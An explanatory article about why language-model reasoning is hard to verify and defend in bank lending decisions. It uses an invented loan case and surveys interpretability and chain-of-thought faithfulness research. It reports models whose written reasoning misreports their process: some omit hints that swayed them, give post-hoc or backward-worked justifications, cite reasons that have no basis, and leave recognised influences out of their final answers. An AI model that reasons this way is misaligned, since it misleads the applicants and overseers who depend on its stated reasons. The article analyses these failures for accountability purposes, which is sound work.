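# Why black-box AI reasoning is hard to verify, reproduce and defend in regulated settings

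## What must a regulated decision be able to show?

People can see a black box's inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Many AI models now in commercial use are black boxes. This matters little for much everyday work, but it matters more when a bank refuses a loan, a hospital chooses a treatment or an insurer rejects a claim, because the people affected and the authorities that oversee these institutions can often demand an account of the decision.

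In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, considered banks that wanted to rate borrowers using their own internal models. It warned that a black box that bank staff did not understand well "does not provide confidence over the rating process" (quoted in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). The models of that time were mostly statistical formulas. Language models make this problem worse, and they add a new one because they also produce fluent explanations of their own output.

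### Language models in brief

A large language model is a neural network that is trained on text and writes its output one token at a time. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, often billions, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit the examples. To produce a sentence, the model computes a score for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

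A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token. In principle this makes the system deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, but in practice answers can still vary.

The chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one. OpenAI released an early example, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models tend to do better than ordinary language models on logic, mathematics and programming. Their chain of thought may leave out what drove the answer. It still looks very useful to a firm that must account for its decisions, because it resembles the working a human analyst would leave in the file.

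### A loan application

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a $20,000 loan. The file contains an application form, payslips, bank statements and a letter from the applicant's employer. A language model reads the file, writes a page of reasoning and recommends refusing the loan. A loan officer reads the page and signs the refusal. The outside company that supplied the model is the provider, and the bank is the deployer.

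A bank that uses a model to decide on an application may have to explain the decision to the applicant and show its supervisor how it tested the model. If the applicant sues a year later, the bank may also have to reconstruct the decision for a court.

The case is invented but close to current practice. Banks let AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without revising their own rules to match, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Other banks have started with narrower tasks. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent at TD that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications.

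### Verify, reproduce, defend

Verification means checking that a particular output is correct, which requires ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the model. For a loan, the natural ground truth is whether the borrower repays. But the bank learns this only about the people it lends to, so nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Much of the burden therefore shifts to validation, which means testing, before and during use, that a model is fit for its purpose. Validation includes comparing a model's outputs with what later happened across many cases, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls outcomes analysis. A bank can do this for a language model too, at least for the loans it grants. It is not settled how far US supervisors will insist on this. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies excluded generative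 AI from that guidance. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that by November the advocacy group Better Markets was criticising an AI framework from the OCC, another federal bank regulator, for neglecting applicants whom algorithms refuse without clear reasons.

Reproducibility means that someone else, or the same firm later, can get the same result from the same input. To meet the court's request, the bank must reproduce its decision using the file as it stood on the day, the same version of the model and the same settings. If the rerun recommends approval, the bank will have trouble defending the original refusal, even if it was sensible.

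Defending a decision means justifying it to someone entitled to question it. In 1976, the US Congress gave refused borrowers a right to reasons so that they could benefit from knowing why they were refused. The reason might be a recent change of job or too much existing debt, according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Someone who knows the reason can correct a mistake in the file, or pay down a debt and apply again.

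Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the bodies calling for explainability have no agreed definition of it, so the standard a decision must meet depends on who is asking. US agencies define explainability as how an AI approach "uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks that the people affected be able to understand how the system arrived at an outcome. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority looks for workings that people can understand in non-technical terms. An engineer's diagram might satisfy the US definition without helping an applicant understand the decision.

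According to the same paper's summary, the Swiss regulator FINMA has observed that nobody can understand, explain or reproduce some AI results, or therefore assess them critically. Understanding, explaining and reproducing a result are separate demands, and a bank that meets one may have done nothing towards the others.

### How the demands come apart

The first requirement is that a decision can be repeated. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) built 8,373 pairs of applications from real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023. Both versions in a pair had the same income, loan amount, debt and ratio of loan to property value, and only the neighbourhood differed. One version kept the original district, where Black, Hispanic or Asian residents were numerous, and the other substituted a mostly white district in the same metropolitan area with a similar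 relative income. The study gave every version to four small open models at temperature zero, so that a given prompt would return the same output each time.

One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 54.7% of the New York applications from majority-Hispanic districts, but 34.0% of the same applications after they were moved to a white district. If a neighbourhood's ethnic make-up should not count, at least one decision was wrong in every case where the two versions got opposite results. Running the model again would repeat the error, so a bank could reproduce such a decision perfectly and still be unable to defend it.

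The study shows that a repeatable answer can be wrong, but its percentages do not apply to the bank in the running case. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and the team did not test the larger commercial systems that lenders are more likely to buy. The prompts also lacked credit scores and savings, which real underwriters see. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood because they had so little other information.

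A decision can also be right but come with no reason. Credit scoring had this problem before language models. The most accurate models on standard credit tests are ensembles of decision trees, which combine the results of many small branching rules. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), their advantage over simpler, readable models is large enough that lenders are unwilling to give it up. Such an ensemble may rank borrowers very well but give the loan officer only a number. The paper treats this as incomplete, since a lender owes the applicant and the supervisor a defensible account of the score as well as the score itself.

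A model can refuse two groups at similar rates but give them different reasons. In the mortgage study, Mistral-7B refused the two versions of each application at almost the same rate, so an audit of outcomes alone would have found little wrong. But the models also had to choose their reasons from nine standard codes, and these reasons differed between the versions. One code was "Other", which identifies no problem that an applicant could correct or an auditor could check. Among New York applications that Mistral-7B refused in both versions, it chose "Other" for 51.3% of those set in majority-Hispanic districts and for 7.7% of the same applications set in white ones.

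Other reasons sound right but have no basis. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for financial work, cited credit history in 52.6% of the Georgia refusals set in majority-Black districts and in 45.9% of the matching white versions. The prompt contained no credit history. This error is particularly troublesome because most people would expect a refusal letter to mention credit history, so neither the applicant nor a busy loan officer would have much reason to query it.

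Readers' opinions of an explanation don't show whether it is faithful, that is, whether it reflects what actually produced the answer. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) reports on a language model tuned to decide mortgage applications and write out the reasons. Expert underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred its explanations to those of an untuned model on measures including clarity and trust. That is a real gain for anyone who has to read the letters, but they were judging only the text. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that US law on credit refusals requires faithful reasons. If they are right, a high trust rating cannot substitute for faithfulness, and it makes matters worse when the explanation has no basis.

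### The same file on a scorecard

Credit scorecards, which banks have long used, make all of this easier. A scorecard is a lookup table that turns facts about a borrower into points, which add up to the credit score. *About Credit Scorecards*, a guide from the software maker MathWorks, describes how modellers build one. They sort past borrowers into bands, for instance by age or income, and measure how well each band separates people who repaid from people who did not. They then use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find which characteristics work best in combination, and scale and round the results into points.

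Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 200, applied to the applicant in the running case. The fourth column gives the average points of applicants who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant's file | Points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 43% | 25 | 55 | −30 |
| Time in current job | 7 months | 20 | 45 | −25 |
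| Savings | Under one month's spending | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Time at current address | 6 years | 35 | 30 | +5 |
| Missed payments in past two years | None | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| **Total** | | **155** | **205** | **−50** |

The applicant falls 45 points short of the pass mark, and the bank can read the reasons off the last column. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's official commentary on refusal notices, accepts the method of finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the people who barely passed. The letter would name debt payments, time in current job and probably savings. It need not explain why a short time in a job counts against anyone. The commentary requires only that the reasons be ones the bank actually scored, even if the applicant would not see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness.

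The table also shows what would have changed the result. Suppose the full scorecard gives 40 points for one to three years in a job and 60 points for debt payments below 30% of income. Another year in the job would raise the total to 175, and lower debt payments alone would raise it to 190. Both together would raise it to 210, enough to get the loan. A court, or anyone else with the file and the scorecard, can reconstruct the refusal by hand in a minute.

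Points can be traceable and still be wrong. If the bank fitted its scorecard to borrowers from a period when people changed jobs less often, 20 points for seven months may be too harsh, and the bank will repeat the same mistake for every applicant. The supervisor's question about testing therefore applies here too. A scorecard also ignores any information it has no row for. Suppose the employer's letter explains that the applicant spent nine years at a sister company and moved across seven months ago. A human underwriter would probably give that some weight, but the scorecard cannot. A language model can take in the letter along with everything else in the file, which is a large part of its appeal to a bank.

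Now suppose the model's page on the same file gives sensible reasons. It mentions the 43% of income that goes on debt, the seven months in the job and the thin savings, and concludes that the employer's letter does not outweigh them. These are almost the same reasons as the scorecard's, but no table connects them to the result. The scorecard showed that the debts lost the applicant 30 points. The model's page has no such figure, and nobody can calculate the refusal from its reasons. Checking the scorecard's result took only addition. With the model, the bank could change the job to three years and run the file again, which would show something about how the model responds, but that is an experiment with its own room for error.

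It is not obvious which of two standards the page has to meet. The CFPB commentary distinguishes scoring systems, where the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, from judgemental ones, where they must be factors the person deciding actually reviewed. The language model has no list of scored factors, and the loan officer who signed the refusal may have reviewed little beyond the page the model wrote.

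## Why can nobody read a model's reasoning directly?

The bank in the running case has the page its model wrote, but to learn what produced the refusal, it would have to examine the model's computation. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify people, including credit scoring systems. Companies and states keep some systems secret. Many people lack the training to read a system even when they can see it. Machine learning can also be opaque because of how it works and the scale at which it runs, so even an expert with full access may be unable to understand it.

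A contract term or a court order can overcome secrecy, and a bank that lacks expertise can hire it. A scorecard can be opaque for both reasons, because the bank may keep its points table confidential and the applicant may never have heard of logistic regression. But anyone who obtains the table can follow the reasons for a refusal. The four language models in the mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues were open, so anyone can download every number in them, yet nobody can read the reasons for a refusal from those numbers.

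The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that bears on knowing its result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits mean the person could not know all of this. Rough arithmetic suggests how a language model qualifies. A model with eight billion parameters typically uses each of them about once per token, so writing a page of 700 tokens takes more than five trillion multiplications, which a person checking one per second would need nearly 180,000 years to get through.

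Nobody has to check every multiplication if a shorter description captures what matters. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is largely a search for such descriptions. Humphreys's definition is relative to a person and a time, and better tools could change what people can know.

### When the provider keeps the text back

Companies can also keep a model's chain of thought secret. OpenAI withheld o1-preview's raw chain of thought and showed ChatGPT users a model-written summary instead. Google and Anthropic began returning summaries for their own reasoning models in 2025. One reason is that competitors can train their models on the raw text. The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1 in January 2025 as a reasoning model whose full chain of thought users could read and whose parameters they could download. A bank that runs an open model on its own machines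 can store everything the model writes.

A summary is a new text, generated in a separate step, and it can omit parts of the raw chain of thought. Suppose the raw chain of thought mentioned a loan applicant's neighbourhood and the summary left that out. The loan officer would sign the refusal without seeing the sentence a supervisor would most want to see. A deployer therefore needs to know whether its contract provides the raw chain of thought or a summary before it files either as the reasoning behind a decision.

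### Many computations, one answer

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens. They alternate with layers of neurons, small units that each compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the list and use the result to adjust those numbers. After the last layer, the software converts the final list into scores for the next token. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of its research for general readers, Anthropic writes that the strategies a model learns in training arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

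Researchers can still sometimes find recognisable steps in a model's reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies of questions that require a model to combine two facts. In several of these studies, early layers worked out the connecting fact and later layers used it. But models also take shortcuts, going straight from the question to an associated answer without working out the connecting fact. In one of the studies, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed the shortcuts.

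A model can work through intermediate steps and use a shortcut at the same time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. One route inside the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while another went straight from Dallas to Austin. Almost every prompt they examined involved several such routes, some reinforcing each other and some competing.

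This makes it hard to identify causes by removing them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. If researchers switch off one route and the answer stays the same, that route may still have contributed, because the others can be enough without it. Similarly, if the applicant's debts and low savings would each have led to a refusal, deleting the savings from the loan file doesn't change the decision, and the bank could wrongly conclude that the savings never counted.

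### The sum of 36 and 59

Attribution graphs give the most detailed picture so far of a commercial model's internal steps. They show how parts of the model influence one another and the next token. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, so the graphs use "features" instead of neurons. Features are learned patterns of internal activity that often match a concept people recognise, such as Texas or rhyming.

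In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a replacement model in which features stand in for the neurons, then trace which features drove which others on a given prompt. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement had 30 million features. It did not match the original perfectly, so they added error terms to fill the gap, and these have no readable meaning. They then removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

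The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model and must be tested. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones. The model then answered "Sacramento", as we would expect if identifying the state was an intermediate step.

They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One route estimated the size of the answer. In it, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to features for a sum near 92. A parallel route handled only the last digits, where a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5. The model had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. Combining the two routes gives 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

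When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in schools. The researchers traced the answer again within that conversation and found the same features for rough size and last digits as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its own way of adding during training.

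*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the addition case as an omission, in which the model's account leaves out a shortcut but can still be useful if someone validates it. That seems a little generous, because the account also includes a step, carrying the 1, that the graph showed no sign of. But the model gave this account only after it had answered. A model that writes out the carrying before it answers might rely on it, and researchers have tested for this kind of reliance by planting hints in questions. The bank's situation is closest to the addition case when it asks a model to justify a refusal already issued. The justification could then describe a valid method and support a correct result, but still misstate how the decision was made.

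The method worked better in a medical example. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked for the one other symptom worth checking. The model proposed visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active inside the model, and the pregnancy and blood pressure features contributed most to activating them. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder disorders that the model had also represented. A doctor could use this information about which diagnosis lay behind the model's suggestion. In another case, where the model suggested asking about chest pain, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether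 it was weighing one heart condition against another.

These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also warned against using such tools as grounds for trusting medical answers without a human expert. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, consider this kind of intervention test the best standard available, but point out that each graph took a great deal of human effort.

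A graph traces the choice of a single token, and the page the model wrote has hundreds. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a bank that rents a closed model does not have. The bank might persuade the provider to investigate one disputed refusal, but it could not put a graph in every loan file.

### How far single neurons have one job

If neurons were readable, researchers could do without the replacement model and its errors. Neurons are usually said to seem unreadable because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. A neuron can respond to unrelated things even in a network with enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

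Several studies in 2026 made neurons look more promising. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a computation takes no more neurons than learned features, which removed one reason for preferring features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the much broader claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers had misread the famous examples of muddled neurons. For instance, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cars and cats. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

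Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. In one example from the essay, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs, while someone who had watched it develop would probably see one.

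In November, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic used a more specific test that looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the name John in both cases.

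None of this yet lets anyone read a decision. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. That still leaves 320 neurons per layer for each token, or 224,000 activations in every layer over a 700-token page. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), reports a similar test on 23 open models and finds that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

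Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research group, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's may conflict less than they seem to, since researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how thousands of them combine. The bank needs to know how they combine. A neuron that fires on "seven months in current job" would show that the model had registered the fact, but not how much weight the fact carried relative to the employer's letter.

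Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Full understanding may still come, but a bank choosing a model today cannot plan on it.

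### Descriptions of activations in words

Another 2026 method, which Anthropic researchers call a natural language autoencoder, seems to offer a plain-English description of what the model was computing, which is what a bank or regulator would like best. It starts from an activation, the list of numbers inside the model at one layer and one token. One adapted copy of the model turns this list into a few short phrases, and another copy tries to rebuild the list from the phrases alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list is close to the original.

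Šekrst and Geld object that success at this task shows only that the phrases contain enough information to identify the activation. The phrases can do that and still misdescribe what the activation does. Suppose the method described one of the loan model's activations as "short job tenure makes this applicant risky". The rebuilding copy might succeed just because the phrase mentions job tenure and a loan applicant. The training would not have checked whether the tenure made the applicant risky, which is the claim the bank would want to put in its refusal letter.

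The fluency of the phrases isn't evidence either. Šekrst and Geld explain that the training goal does not require readable text. The descriptions stay in good English because the developers first trained the describing copy on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for drifting from that style. Across the three Claude models the developers tested, the rebuilt lists recover about 60–80% of the variation in the original activations. This figure measures how well two lists of numbers match, so a description could score well and still contain a false statement. Each version of the tool also covers only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

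The method has nonetheless led to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated English speakers as if they were Russian, and the descriptions helped the developers trace this to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not. In one test, the researchers changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and applied the difference to the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. So the descriptions can track something that affects the output. Anthropic reads them for broad themes and looks for confirmation from other methods, which seems right, but a one-sentence description concerning one loan would have no such support.

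### SHAP and LIME

Banks already use a more limited kind of explanation, feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of responsibility for an output. ("Feature" here means an input such as income, not a pattern inside the network.) These methods change the inputs and record what happens to the output, so they don't need access to the model's internals.

LIME, one of the two best-known explanation methods, makes many altered copies of one applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model for similar applicants, and the weights serve as the explanation. The alterations are random, so two runs on the same applicant can give somewhat different weights.

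The other method, SHAP, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort among its participants. For example, a model might give an applicant a risk score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.2 with neither income nor debt known, 0.5 with only income, 0.3 with only debt, and 0.9 with both. Together the two inputs add 0.7, which SHAP divides between them. Each input's share depends on which one the model gets first, so Shapley's rule averages the shares over both orders.

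| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.45** | **0.25** |

The shares add up to 0.7, as they should. For n inputs, the general formula for the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v is the model's score when it has only the inputs in brackets. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

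An input's Shapley share is a fair division of responsibility for the score, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant changed that input. Here, income alone raises the score by 0.3 and debt alone by 0.1, and another 0.3 appears only when the model has both. Shapley's rule splits this joint effect equally, so debt's share is 0.25. Suppose, as is common, that a "missing" input means one set to a typical value. An applicant who brought their debts down to that value would then cut the score by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5.

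A scorecard does not have this problem. Its points add up, so there are no joint effects and the order makes no difference. If the baseline is the average points of applicants who only just passed, the Shapley values for the applicant in the running case are exactly the differences in the scorecard's last column: −30 for debt payments, −25 for time in the job, and so on. The method works best on models that were already readable, which is one argument for using such models when a firm owes people reasons. It also works fairly well on models that are nearly additive.

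Scoring each word by deleting different combinations of words works poorly on long texts. A computer can quickly test all 32 combinations of five inputs, but the number of combinations for a 3,000-token loan file is more than 900 digits long, so any method can sample only a tiny fraction of them. It is also unclear what a missing word should mean. Deleting "not" from "the applicant has not missed a payment" reverses a fact about the applicant, and other deletions leave broken sentences unlike anything the model usually reads. Words also depend on each other for their meaning. The employer's letter matters because it links seven months in one job to nine years at a sister company, and a list of small scores for "seven", "nine" and "sister" would not convey that link.

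The bank could learn more by treating each document as one input. Running the file again without the letter would show whether the letter made a difference, but not how it affected the model's reasoning. The bank would still have to choose a number to explain, such as the probability that the model's next token is "refuse". By that point the model's input includes its own page of reasoning. If the page has just concluded that the debts are too high, the explanation may attribute most of the probability to that sentence and little to the payslips and bank statements. The bank still would not know what led the model to write that sentence.

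## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Nobody can yet read the loan model's computation, so the bank has to rely on the page of reasoning the model wrote. There is a reasonable case for trusting the page if the model wrote it before the recommendation, because the model then computed the recommendation partly from the page. That case doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59, which it wrote after giving the answer.

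Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning may not affect the answer. The contents of the file may make a refusal almost certain before the model writes anything, and the reasoning would then only justify that result. Researchers have tried for several years to measure how often this happens, but they disagree about what their tests show.

### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the output. For a chain of thought, they split this into four conditions.

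*Causal relevance* means that each step affects the answer. A step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose the bank changes "savings are thin" to "savings are ample" in the model's written reasoning and lets the model continue from there. If the model still recommends refusal, that sentence probably had little effect on the answer, although the debts may have been enough without it.

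*Causal dependence* means the conclusion comes from the reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model correctly works out that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may go through the same steps but copy 32 into the last one, without mentioning where the number came from.

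*Completeness* means that the reasoning discloses every critical cause, though not necessarily every internal computation. If the applicant's neighbourhood changed the decision, the bank's page must include it, even if the page leaves out thousands of neurons.

*Soundness* means that the reasoning follows proper standards, such as logic or the law. This condition fits badly with the others, because a faithful account of a model's poor reasoning would contain that poor reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, yet they also describe the four conditions as jointly necessary. It is simpler for a bank to treat soundness separately. A page that gave the applicant's ethnicity as the reason for refusal might be perfectly faithful, but the bank would still be in serious trouble.

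### The hint test

Completeness is hard to check because nobody has a full list of what caused an answer. Researchers get around this by adding a cause themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to C.
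4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the professor.

If the model switches its answer on 100 questions and 30 of the chains mention the professor, the score is 30%. Only the hint changed between the two prompts, so it very probably caused the switch, though a few answers may have changed by chance. The third step matters because a model that ignores the hint has no influence to report.

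In 2023, before reasoning models existed, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues, described a test in which the options in a prompt were arranged so that the correct choice always fell in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. None of the explanations mentioned the order of the options, and each gave detailed reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

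Reasoning models mention what influenced their answers more often than ordinary language models do, but they still often leave it out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. In another 2025 study, by Chua and Evans, R1 acknowledged such influences 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model from the same company.

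With the hint test, researchers infer what happened inside the model from its behaviour. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues could also look inside the model. They gave Claude a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation, which passed through the value 0.8 and arrived at 4. Their attribution graph showed that Claude had worked backwards, producing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

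### Why the scores differ so much

The largest of these studies, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), gave 12 open models 498 exam questions with the same six kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues used. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Two models, both with 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

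DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit and so easier to mention, that the company serving the model may have updated it, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A model's score therefore also depends on the hints and the judge.

Young's data show how much the judge matters. The main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether each chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. The alternative method first searched for words such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgement of the hint. It sent only the remaining chains to a panel of three other models.

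| Hint | Main judge | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag marks this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All five** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

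The sixth kind of hint, which reorders the options, adds no text for a word search to find. Nearly every chain that switched to the professor's answer mentions the professor, but the main judge classified only about half of them as relying on the hint. Presumably many of the others mention the professor's view and then argue for the same option as if on independent grounds. A loan officer who read such a chain would know that the hint was there, but not that it had decided the answer.

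Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the word search but seventh under the main judge, so a bank that wanted to buy the most faithful model would choose a different one depending on the method. Young's claim that the ranking stays stable under both methods therefore seems too generous.

Loan files can contain notes similar to the hints that scored lowest under the main judge. A note that the bank refused the same applicant last year resembles the model's supposed earlier answer, and a branch manager's comment that the application looks weak resembles the professor's opinion. Exam questions differ too much from lending for the percentages to carry over, but a bank testing its own model could start by adding and removing notes like these.

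### What the customer sees

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and then a separate final answer, which is often all the user gets. Young searched both texts for words related to the hint. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Qwen3.5-27B had the smallest gap, with 99.3% and 79.9%.

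Young describes this as models suppressing what they recognised in their reasoning. It may partly reflect the format, since the final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short and leave out most of the reasoning, including the hint. The word search also cannot distinguish a chain that relies on a hint from one that only mentions it. Young treats these figures as a guide to the direction and size of the gap rather than as precise measurements.

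Whatever the cause, the customer is worse off than the bank. Suppose the loan model's chain of thought discusses the branch manager's comment at length, but the final answer lists only debts, job tenure and savings. If the refusal letter is based on the final answer, the applicant will try to improve those three things and never learn that the comment influenced the outcome. The bank could find the comment if it had kept the chain of thought. Filing only the final answer therefore carries the same risk as filing a provider's summary.

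### Getting models to disclose more

A bank might try to solve the problem by instructing the model. Mehta (2026) tested this approach in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, a study of 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. When given an ordinary request to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of their responses.

Mehta counted every trial with a hint, not just those where the hint changed the answer, so this result is not comparable with Anthropic's, even though it looks worse. In one of the published examples, the model was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag marked a wrong option as verified. The model answered correctly and did not mention the tag. The omission was harmless because the tag had not influenced the answer.

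Mehta's attempts to raise the figure are more informative. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%). Telling them to check for hints and report any they found raised the figure to 100%, or to 85–90% in a follow-up with more kinds of hint. But with the same instruction and no hints in the questions, the models still reported hints in 150 of 220 trials. In another experiment, accuracy was lower with the instruction (27.7%, against 43.6% without it), and the models followed the misleading hint more often (53.2%, against 29.5%). Mehta suggests that discussing a hint makes it more prominent. The questions were not matched across conditions, so harder questions may explain some of the change.

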